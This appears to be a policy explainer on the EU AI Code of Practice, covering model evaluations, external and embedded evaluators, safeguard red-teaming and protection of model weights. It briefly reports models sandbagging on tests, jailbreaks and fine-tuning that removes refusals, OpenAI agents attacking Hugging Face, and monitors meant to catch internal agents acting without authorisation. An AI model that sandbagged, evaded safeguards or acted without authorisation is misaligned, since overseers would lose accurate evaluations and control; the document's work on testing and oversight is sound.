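Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations. Signatories can choose their methods, and the Code's examples include question-and-answer sets, practical tasks, simulations, red-teaming and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Signatories must include some open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed list of tasks, because a list covers only the problems its author thought of. For a risk like loss of control, testers also need to study what the model tends to do (its propensities) as well as what it can do.

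A model's first answer to a simple question often doesn't show everything it can do, so Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation, which means drawing out the model's abilities. Testers can give the model more computing time for each answer, write better prompts, connect it to software tools, or fine-tune it. They can also use scaffolding, code that lets a model work through a long task in many steps. The signatory must go at least as far as the attackers in its scenarios could, so better prompts aren't enough if a scenario involves a well-funded group that could fine-tune the model. The signatory must also test the model with the kinds of tools its customers are likely to use.

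Refusals can hide a model's capabilities in a test. If a model declines 90 of 100 biology questions and gets the other 10 right, its score of 10% reflects its refusal training more than its knowledge. Appendix 3.4 therefore requires that the evaluation team have adequate access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which may be a "helpful-only" model that its developer hasn't trained to refuse. The signatory must also provide enough engineering support to find refusals and software bugs that lower the score.

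Models also sometimes score too low because they detect a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The signatory must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk. Nearly all the rules on elicitation guard against scores that are too low rather than too high, which seems only partly right to me.

A company that wants to release its model has an interest in a low score, so the bias toward high scores helps offset that incentive. But an inflated score could keep a harmless model off the market or draw attention away from a worse risk.

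The signatory uses the tests and desk research to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate", as a matrix, or as ranges of probability and damage in euros. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore submit estimates in different forms, which the AI Office would struggle to compare.

### How rigorous the tests have to be

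Appendix 3.1 requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself. A signatory can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and graders who don't know which answers had the model's help. It also has to keep the test questions out of the training data, because the model could otherwise memorise the answers.

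External validity means the result is a good guide to what the model does outside the test. For example, the signatory might document how the test environment differs from the real world. Reproducibility means other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

These aims can conflict. A multiple-choice biology test is easy to rerun, but it shows little about whether the model would help someone in a laboratory. An uplift study with volunteers is more realistic but much harder to repeat, so a signatory will usually need both kinds of test.

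The tests must also be at least state of the art, a term that Article 55 doesn't define. Samwald and colleagues define it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, which they define as what the providers of such models accept as best. So a signatory can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use it too. It may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk.

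Under Appendix 3.4, the evaluation team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the subject, and the Code suggests a relevant doctorate or three years of relevant work as signs of this expertise. The team also needs enough staff, and enough computing power for long runs and reruns. At least 20 business days, including time to design the tests and analyse the results, is appropriate for most risks and methods. The figure is an example and not a fixed minimum, but a company that gave its testers only a week would need to justify the shorter time.

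### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The Code doesn't set a pass mark either. Under Commitment 4, each signatory must set and justify its own pass mark in its Framework. For the four specified risks, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model hasn't reached. For other risks, it may use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

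The company's Framework must outline the safeguards and security mitigations each tier would require, including the tier its models have not yet reached. It must also estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. The taskforce meeting that CADE described also covered such forecasts.

The signatory must leave a safety margin when it compares its results with the tiers. The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the test, tests that didn't elicit the model's full capabilities, and safeguards that people might circumvent. The Code doesn't specify how wide the margin should be.

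If the risks aren't acceptable, the signatory must not proceed. It has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards or security mitigations, and then identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are now acceptable. The signatory assesses its own results, but the AI Office can read its reasons.

A possible loophole is the "marginal-risk" clause, which applies when a competitor has released a potentially unsafe model and the signatory wants to take more risk in response. The argument for such clauses is that a model adds less risk if a similar one is already available, and the Code does tell signatories to consider what other models can do. But Measure 4.2 lets a signatory proceed only if its own model's risks are acceptable, and the standard would fall for every company if each used another's model to justify its own risks.

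In July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The German outlet Digital Magazin takes this to mean that pointing to a competitor isn't enough, and adds that the AI Office hasn't yet presented a final method for judging such cases.

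### Testing whether the safeguards hold

Article 55 leaves it unclear whether a model must be robust or only well tested. Measure 5.1 settles this for signatories by requiring their safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaks and fine-tuning that removes refusals. Careful testing and documentation don't meet this standard if the safeguards fail easily. The robustness required depends on the risk and on how the company releases the model.

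Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test whether their safeguards work as planned, how far people have circumvented them or could, and how likely they are to become less effective. The more a signatory relies on a safeguard to judge a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. For example, a jailbreak on biology matters little if the model can't do anything dangerous in that field even when testers fully elicit its capabilities, but if it can, the case for releasing it may depend entirely on the safeguards.

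This explains why Measure 3.2 lists red-teaming only as an example even though Article 55 makes adversarial testing compulsory. Under the Code, a signatory with a harmless enough model could test its safeguards very little. It would still need some adversarial testing to satisfy the Act, though elicitation that pushes a model towards harmful tasks might well count.

Filters outside the model can also count in the assessment, because under the Code's recitals it should include the surrounding system and other software, as far as the signatory can reasonably foresee them.

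Neither kind of test can replace the other. When a chatbot with all its safeguards on gives no dangerous answer, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may not know the answer. Testing the helpful-only version can distinguish these two explanations, but it can't measure how hard it is for an ordinary customer to get the same help.

### Lighter tests and full assessments

A signatory doesn't have to run a full assessment every time it changes a model. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests, often automated, which needn't meet the standards of Appendix 3. It runs them at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its Framework, such as a certain amount of training compute, a stage of development, a set date or when more users get access. If a lighter test finds something worrying, the signatory has to widen its assessment or start a full one.

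The full assessment is due at least before release, and again whenever something seriously undermines the company's reasons for calling the risks acceptable. It can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. The Code sets no maximum gap between lighter tests, so a company could set its trigger points far apart and be late to notice a jump in capabilities. The AI Office sees the trigger points in the company's Framework and can question them.

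### What goes into the Model Report

Under Commitment 7, the signatory describes its tests and decisions in a Model Report. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with how the testers elicited the model's capabilities, how they scored the model and, where applicable, how it compares with humans. For each relevant evaluation, the signatory adds at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks. Random sampling makes it harder to show only favorable examples, but readers can't learn much from five samples of a test with thousands of questions.

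The report must also compare the risks the model poses when safeguards and security mitigations are in place with the risks posed by the fully elicited model. This comparison draws on both kinds of test, and the difference in risk shows how much the signatory relies on its mitigations. The signatory must describe the limitations of its safeguards and list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for release would no longer hold.

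The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, as long as the signatory sends an interim report without delay. The interim report gives the reasons for release and any major changes to the risk landscape, but not the test results. The Code does not require the signatory to wait for a reply, so customers may be using a model before anyone at the AI Office has read about its tests. The public receives at most a summary of the report.

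### How use after release feeds back into testing

Tests before release rest on assumptions about who will use the model and what for. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to check those assumptions against what happens after release. They can collect user feedback, pay people who report flaws, watch public forums for patterns of misuse, and analyse logs in ways that protect privacy. A signatory that offers the model through its own chatbot or other product must monitor it there. It must also give independent external evaluators free access to the released model, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

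On 17 July 2026 the AI Office discussed this measure with the Signatory Taskforce, a group it chairs where signatories work out how to apply the Code. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Office explained how data on real use can complement tests before release and help providers find risks afterwards. Digital Magazin reports that such data should inform several steps of the risk assessment. The Code has required monitoring from the start, so Digital Magazin overstates the change when it describes this as a shift from a snapshot to continuous observation. Still, the discussion suggests that the AI Office won't accept monitoring as a formality. Its first formal requests for information, in late August 2026, also covered monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory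 Powers*.

Usage data doesn't show providers every jailbreak. A provider may overlook one that disguises a dangerous request as harmless, because the request can look harmless in the logs too. If people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the provider has no logs and depends on forums, researchers and user reports.

### A worked case: a model that might help with biological weapons

Suppose Sollund, a company that has signed the Code of Practice, is about to release its first model above the compute threshold, and the model is good at biology. Sollund will offer it as a chatbot and through an API, but won't release the model's parameters or let customers fine-tune it. This example uses the real deadlines, but the company, its tiers and its results are invented.

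During training, Sollund notifies the Commission that the model will pass the threshold. It then has four weeks to confirm its Framework, which must also be ready at least two weeks before release. Sollund gives the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the Framework. Sollund's main scenario is a small group with some university training in biology, no experience with weapons, and several months to work with the model.

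The Framework defines three tiers by the results of an uplift study. Volunteers with a similar background work on harmless stand-in tasks. Half the volunteers have only the internet, and the other half also have the model. Specialists mark the work out of 100 without knowing who had the model. A gain of less than 10 points puts the model in tier 1, a gain of 10 to 29 points puts it in tier 2, and anything higher puts it in tier 3. Sollund will release a tier 2 model only with strong safeguards, and it won't release a tier 3 model until it has developed better safeguards.

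| Test | Safeguards | What Sollund wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Automated biology quiz during training | Off | Is the model improving faster than expected? |
| Uplift study on the helpful-only version, with the tools customers will have | Off | How much could the model help the group in the scenario? |
| Red-teaming of the finished product | All on | Can people get round the safeguards? |
| Red-teaming with one safeguard missing | One off at a time | Which safeguards does the protection depend on? |

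Sollund runs the quiz each time the training compute doubles. The score jumps near the end of training, so the company starts preparing the full assessment early.

In the uplift study, the 50 volunteers with only the internet average 31 points and the 50 with the model average 47, a gain of 16. Scores in each group have a standard deviation of 20, so the standard error of the gain is

√(20²/50 + 20²/50) = 4 points

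and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 24. With only five volunteers in each group, it would have run from about −9 to 41 and covered all three tiers, so the study would have been useless for the decision. Sollund takes the upper end, 24, and adds five points in case its testers missed a better way to elicit the model. The result is 29, which puts the model at the very top of tier 2.

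The outcome now depends on the safeguards. Testers make 400 attempts to get dangerous help from the finished product, and specialists judge that 12 of the answers, or 3%, would be really useful. Sollund's Framework allows no more than 1%. When the testers switch off one safeguard at a time, they find the filter and the refusal training miss the same requests, so having both helps less than Sollund thought.

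The company improves the filter, checks that it still lets medical students ask ordinary questions, and repeats the assessment. This time, 2 of 400 new attempts (0.5%) succeed, and the monitoring software flags both accounts. An independent external evaluator has also tested the model. Sollund decides the risk is acceptable, although a real attacker may be more inventive than its testers.

If Sollund had planned to publish the parameters, only the refusal training would have counted, and its testers would have had to try removing that training by fine-tuning. The release would have been hard to justify because the model was so close to tier 3.

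Sollund sends the AI Office its Model Report by release day. The report covers the uplift study and both rounds of red-teaming, including the one that went badly. Some of the random samples in it contain dangerous biological information, and Sollund may redact the report only if national security laws require it, so it sends the report through a secure channel. The report also lists what would undermine Sollund's decision to release the model, such as a jailbreak that works more than 1% of the time.

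Two months later, Sollund's staff find such a jailbreak on a public forum. They block it, redo the assessment and update the report. Sollund gives the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

In the fourth month, Sollund wants to connect the model to specialised biology software. Because this deliberate change could make the model more capable, Sollund must finish the full assessment and the updated report before releasing the change to customers. A new uplift study of the same size finds a gain of 22 points. The upper end of the interval is now 30, and adding the five extra points gives 35, well into tier 3. Sollund keeps the software disconnected while it works on better safeguards.

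Sollund must still provide an updated report six months after release if the model remains among its most capable and has changed since the last report, unless a more capable one will replace it within a month. If Sollund learns or has good reason to suspect that its model contributed to someone's death, it must send the AI Office an initial incident report within 10 days. The deadline is 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

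## Who may test a model independently of its developer?

Sollund brought in an external evaluator because the Code requires one. Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory must have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests, unless one of two exemptions applies.

The Act itself is less strict and mentions external testing only as an option. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that EU law recommends outside evaluators without requiring them. That is roughly right for Meta, which hasn't signed the Code, but not for OpenAI or Google, which have. The AI Office seems to want more even from companies outside the Code. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes external evaluators as a key element of assessing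 and mitigating systemic risks under Article 55(1)(b). Point (b) doesn't mention external evaluators, so Meta could dispute that reading, but it would still have to convince the Office that in-house tests are enough.

### When a signatory can do without external evaluators

A signatory doesn't need external evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. The Code sets three conditions: the signatory must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks, and nothing else known about the new model may suggest a material increase in risk. The signatory makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could be exempt for biological weapons and still need outside testers for cyberattacks.

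The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025 or have gone through a full assessment, with its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. An older model can therefore qualify even if nobody outside the company ever tested it. This makes little difference for new flagship models, because they will nearly always be more capable than the models of mid-2025. A competitor's closed model usually can't serve as the reference, because the signatory needs enough information to assess it fully, including its parameters.

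The exemption could also loosen over time, because a signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. Suppose a model scores 60 on a biology benchmark and its successor scores 62. The company treats the successor as similarly safe and, after fully assessing it without outside testers, uses it as the reference for a model that scores 64. After five such steps, the score is 70 and no outside tester has seen any of the five new models. The company must justify each use of the exemption in the Model Report, so the AI Office can object, and it would be sensible for the Office to insist on a comparison with the original model.

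The other exemption applies when a signatory searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, which in practice should mean a wider safety margin.

The wording leaves a gap. A company could offer an excellent evaluator three days of testing under a strict confidentiality agreement and be turned down. On a literal reading, the company has then failed to appoint anyone. But the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, and making an offer that no serious evaluator would accept would hardly count as a real search.

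### What evaluators get before a release

External evaluators are entitled to adequate access, information, time and other resources, under the same standards as the company's own test teams. Depending on the risk, this can include the helpful-only version, data on the model's internal workings, the system prompt, relevant training data and the results of earlier tests. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission, which makes it harder to prepare the model for their questions. It may still run background checks on anyone who could gain access to unreleased parameters.

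The meaning of "adequate" is mostly left open. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to make the discussion more precise.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it helps to find | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and answers, sometimes the model's written reasoning; minimal background information | Jailbreaks, and dangerous abilities that show in the answers | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
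| AL2, grey-box | Also some of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities; substantial information | Abilities and weaknesses that the answers alone show poorly | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3, white-box | Full access to the internals, including gradients and fine-tuning; comprehensive information | Hidden abilities, and safeguards that further training can remove | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

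Log-probabilities show the probability a model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries on average. A black-box tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, because 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90. A grey-box tester can calculate the answer's probability from the log-probabilities of its tokens, even if the answer never appears. This depends much less on chance, though it only works for wordings the tester has thought of.

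With white-box access, testers can search for jailbreaks systematically by using gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. They can also fine-tune the model to see how easily its refusals can be removed, or whether it deliberately underperformed on a biology test. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* that evaluators need to examine a model's internals to uncover hidden risks.

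Charnock and colleagues match their levels to the three standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate": AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to more innovative methods. If they are right, AL1 should rarely be enough for a full assessment, because the Code requires tests to be at least state of the art. AL1 might be enough for some minor updates, but many of these would be exempt from external testing.

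In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that, in practice, external evaluators often had only black-box access and days rather than weeks to do their work. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Evaluators are still short of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release in September 2026. It cut the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days, NPR reported, citing SecureBio's disclosure. That is a fifth of the 20 business days in the example in the Code, which OpenAI has signed. An evaluator with ready-made tests may need fewer than 20 days, but four hardly seem adequate if the evaluator had to leave things out.

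Companies have reasons to limit access. An outsider with the helpful-only version could misuse it, and a skilled analyst can infer details of a model's architecture from its log-probabilities. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms, and interfaces that let testers use some internal data without getting the parameters. Company staff have to set these up, often just before a launch, when they have the least time.

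### Free access after release, and protection for good-faith testing

Under Measure 3.5, outside testing continues once customers are using the model. A signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory chooses the evaluators but must publish suitable criteria for judging applications. It may be more selective about who gets the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't train its models on the evaluators' tests without their permission.

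The company also promises not to take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. Technical action presumably includes blocking an account. In return, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing would materially increase the risk.

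It is less clear whether the promise protects a student who finds a jailbreak with an ordinary paid account. The passage refers to evaluators the company has given access to, so a company could argue that the promise protects no one else. A broader reading would better serve the measure's purpose, since people with no connection to the company find many jailbreaks.

### From the drafts to the final text

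Researchers had asked for such protection while the Code was being drafted. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop held by Stanford, MIT, Princeton and others, where many speakers wanted "safe harbors" for outside evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised a system where companies write their own tests and grade themselves.

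Developers preferred more discretion. The month after the Code came out, their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), reported that its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to support their internal ones. The final Code goes further by making external testing the default, so a company that leaves it out has to explain why.

It isn't clear that the external testing requirement became weaker during the drafting. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) listed 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and the final text has ten. But external testing, though placed in an appendix, still binds signatories because Measure 3.2 requires evaluations to follow that appendix. The idea behind the exemption for similarly safe models was already in the March 2025 draft, which told signatories to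 take "safe originator models" into account when analysing risks.

The final text leaves the company more control than critics of self-assessment would like. The company still chooses its evaluators, negotiates the terms with them and, after reading their results, decides whether to release the model. It only has to tell the AI Office why it chose them and whether their input affected the release decision.

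### Are there enough qualified evaluators?

A few dozen organisations worldwide work in this field, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. By a rough calculation, that might be enough. The Code's chairs expected between 5 and 15 providers. If ten providers each release three major models a year, and outsiders test each model for the four specified risks, there would be 120 evaluations a year. At 20 business days each, these would take 2,400 working days, enough to occupy about 11 teams all year.

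The average doesn't show that releases come in bunches, or that far fewer than a few dozen organisations can test whether a model could help with nuclear or biological weapons. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often hear only 10 to 14 days before a public release that they can test a model. A company that gives so little notice can hardly claim the exemption for a failed search, because the Code requires it to start looking for evaluators early.

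Politics may further reduce the number of available evaluators. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Anthropic had also indicated that only American organisations could use its Mythos 5.1 model, according to a letter that the UK's AI Security Institute published in September. The institute relies on voluntary agreements and has since begun testing other new models. The Code doesn't require evaluators to be European, so American companies could still comply by using only American testers, but the EU would then depend on a smaller group that it knows less well.

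The AI Office has begun to work out who is qualified. Under the Code, testers should have expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, proper information security and, where needed, an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to a workshop to help turn these criteria into clearer requirements. Some of those invited already belonged to the Office's Network of Evaluators, which grew out of a December 2024 workshop with more than 70 organisations. The Office selected 20 organisations for the new workshop, mainly for their record in testing models or writing about how to test them, and 19 took part on 15 July.

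At the workshop, the Office proposed scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. An evaluator should know the risk in question, have the skills to test for it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. The European Commission reports positive feedback along with questions and concerns. Participants asked for parts of the scoring system to be clarified and suggested how to score financial and managerial independence, which seems to have been harder to score than qualifications. The Office responded at the workshop and in a written report published on 21 October. It describes its answers as current views that may change as the field develops, so evaluators don't yet have a fixed standard to meet.

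Publishing the scores would also limit the exemption for failed searches, because a company couldn't easily claim that nobody suitable existed while a list of high scorers was online. If the Office averaged the two scores, high expertise could make up for a lack of independence: an evaluator with 9 out of 10 for expertise and 2 for independence would get 5.5. A minimum score for independence would prevent this.

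The scoring covers only the evaluators that companies hire. The Commission may also appoint experts to test a model on its behalf. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, welcomed draft rules that would let these experts see the model's parameters and everything the provider's own employees can see. Under those rules, the experts would be entitled to far more access than SecureBio got.

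### Can an evaluator be independent of a company that pays it?

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares today's evaluators with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. Many evaluators are small, so losing one big client could put them out of business. Their staff may own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to work for a developer later. Koivula and Tlaie cite studies of financial auditing in which such incentives pushed results in the client's favour without outright fraud.

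Refusing payment from developers doesn't remove every conflict of interest. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, takes no money from AI companies but does accept free use of their products. It has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship" with the companies. It also shares a building with some developers' staff, and some people on the project the disclosure covers had close personal relationships with people at those companies. METR deserves credit for publishing this, and such ties are probably common in so small a field.

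A rule against all ties between evaluators and developers would exclude many of the best testers. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist who has worked in the nuclear industry, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the developers. Narrower rules can still help. Apollo Research, for example, bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from its evaluations of that company. But such rules don't give evaluators any bargaining power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says developers can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and he wants laws that make outside evaluations compulsory and specify how thorough they must be. The Code requires outside evaluations for signatories, subject to its exemptions, but only partly specifies how thorough they must be.

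A superficial outside test can make things worse by lending a company credibility. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

### Who gets to read the results

Only evaluators who test a model after its release have the right to publish within 30 business days. Those who test it before release depend more on their contracts. The company must attach their reports to the Model Report and let the evaluators control publication, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A strict agreement could keep a report from the public, and perhaps even from the AI Office. The company would still have to give the Office all test results that matter for understanding the risks, but in its own words and without the evaluator's judgement.

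The Code gives the Office a way to check the company's account. Evaluators can tell the Office directly what access and resources they had, but only if the company arranges it. Some evaluators publish similar information voluntarily under AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and this is how SecureBio's four days became known.

There are good reasons to keep some findings secret. Working instructions for getting past a biology filter help attackers at least as much as they help other researchers. But a company can usually remove the instructions and still publish how often the attack worked, how long the testers had and what they couldn't examine.

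### Evaluators inside the company

External evaluators have mostly tested finished models shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the worst risks, because developers use new models internally long before releasing them. Its main example is the July 2026 break-in, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Apollo, the problem arose so early in development that a test of the final version couldn't have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs a model.

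Embedded evaluation is meant to fill this gap. Outside evaluators work inside the company for an extended period, with employee-like access to its models, systems, staff and documents. Several leaders of large developers backed the idea in September 2026, and detailed proposals followed within weeks.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors first examine how the company monitors its own AI agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended. It calls for continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Two of its eight authors, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, were vice-chairs for the Code, so these ideas may have some influence on EU officials.

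The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, lists independence as its first condition. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, and no payment should depend on what they find. The letter also calls for several evaluators per company, protection from retaliation, direct contact with the board, and the same access as highly privileged employees. It would let companies redact reports only temporarily, and only to protect things like trade secrets, privacy and public safety.

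The first embedded partnership seems to fail the independence condition. In mid-September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, a business partner that also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. According to NPR, the two firms didn't address the possible conflict in their press releases.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies this to the software that watches a company's internal AI agents. One claim is that the monitors cover every internal use, and another is that they would detect an agent acting without authorisation. An evaluator could presumably test the second claim by staging a harmless incident and seeing whether anyone notices. Apollo has announced a pilot with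 OpenAI as a first step towards such work.

GovAI argues that embedding evaluators in the company allows deeper access under stronger security controls, which makes sense if the evaluators work on the company's own machines and the parameters never leave those machines. But evaluators who spend months in the same offices as the developers may become less independent, because they start to see things the developers' way or hope for a job there.

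The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 also raises this problem. The AI Office plans to hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027 and asks whether evaluators need cooling-off periods or should rotate. It also wants proposals on what evaluators should see, how long they should stay, who might grade them, and what grounds would let a company delay or redact their reports.

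The Code doesn't require embedded evaluation, and Appendix 3.5 covers tests of the model, not of the company around it. But the Code requires testing to be at least state of the art, and the call invites opinions on "state-of-the-art embedded evaluations". If the Office treated embedding as the state of the art for a risk like loss of control, a signatory whose outside testers see only the finished model would have to explain why that is enough. There have been so few pilots so far that the Office would struggle to argue in 2027 that embedding is the state of the art.

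## What must developers do to protect models from theft and tampering?

A thief who copies a model's parameters can ignore the terms the company sets for outside evaluators. The company's filters and monitoring don't come with the copy, and the thief can undo much of the refusal training. The company can't recall the copy or block new jailbreaks in it.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one. RAND, an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Running a model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would buy a thief at least 200 million tokens. The thief also needs the model's architecture (how its network is laid out), but may be able to infer it from the parameters. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which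 one of the best models of its time was permanently leaked, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

An intruder might alter a model instead of copying it. A hidden change to a popular model would reach every business that builds on it.

### Which attackers a company must plan for

Commitment 6 of the Code adds detail to the Act's brief requirement for adequate cybersecurity. From training onwards, a signatory must maintain an acceptable level of risk from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Under Measure 6.1, the signatory starts by writing a Security Goal, which states which attackers its security mitigations are meant to stop.

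The goal has to cover outsiders who don't work for a state. Samwald and colleagues describe them as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company. The goal also has to cover accidental leaks and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee, a senior manager or an industrial spy employed by the company. The company's own AI models count as possible insiders.

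Beyond these two groups, the signatory must include any "other expected threat actors", based on its models' current and expected capabilities. Only this phrase covers foreign intelligence services. A signatory could leave them out, but if its model might speed up weapons research, it would struggle to explain why no state would want to steal the model.

Measure 6.2 requires security mitigations that meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4. Each entry in the appendix pairs an objective with a method, such as reducing phishing by filtering emails. A signatory may use another method if it achieves the same objective and the signatory explains how in its Model Report. For instance, a company that rents computers in someone else's data centre might rely on the owner's inspections instead of sending its own staff to look for intruders.

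Developers may also start with lower security and raise it as the model's capabilities grow. This saves effort on a half-trained model, but capabilities don't always rise smoothly. In the worked case, the biology score of the model built by Sollund, the invented company, jumped near the end of training. If Sollund had planned its security for steady progress, its most dangerous model so far would have had protection meant for a weaker one.

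### How Appendix 4 protects the parameters

Any well-run technology company should have the general measures in Appendix 4.1: multi-factor login, strong passwords, regular software updates, email filters and rules for USB sticks. They matter because a thief can start from any employee's laptop. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

Under Appendix 4.2, the company keeps a register of every device and place that holds a copy of the model's parameters, and an alert goes off if someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. It encrypts stored copies, keeps the keys on a dedicated security chip, and decrypts the parameters only for legitimate use, into memory that doesn't retain them. Only people who need to be in the data centre may enter. Where appropriate, the company uses confidential computing, in which special hardware shields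 the parameters even while the model is running.

Few of the many people and programs that have to use a model need to copy it. Under Appendix 4.3, the company therefore authorises each person and program that can access the parameters, and reviews the list at least every six months. It also has the interfaces checked for weaknesses and makes it harder to extract parameters through them, for example by limiting how fast data can leave.

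Such limits work because parameters take up so much space. Stored at two bytes per parameter, Llama 3 405B fills 810 gigabytes. If it were secret, a thief could copy it in about 11 minutes over a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, but would need more than nine days if the connection were capped at one megabyte a second. The cap would hardly affect a server that only sends text, since a megabyte holds about 170,000 English words. It wouldn't stop a patient thief, but it would give the security team time to notice the copying.

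Appendix 4.4 calls for two protections against insiders: background checks on employees and contractors who have or might get access to unreleased parameters, and training that helps staff recognise and report threats. Appendix 4.5 adds periodic "personnel integrity testing". The Code doesn't explain the term, but it could mean offering someone a fake bribe to see how they respond.

The rest of Appendix 4.5 covers checks that the protection works. Red teams try to break into the company's network and buildings, unlike the red-teaming under Commitment 3, which tests the model. Companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws in public-facing systems, and a security team responds to alerts from software that looks for intruders.

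Developers need independent outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and they judge that themselves. This is a weakness, because a team that lacks expertise may not realize it. For tests of the model, by contrast, a company must use outsiders unless it has a reason not to.

### Poisoned data and models that copy themselves

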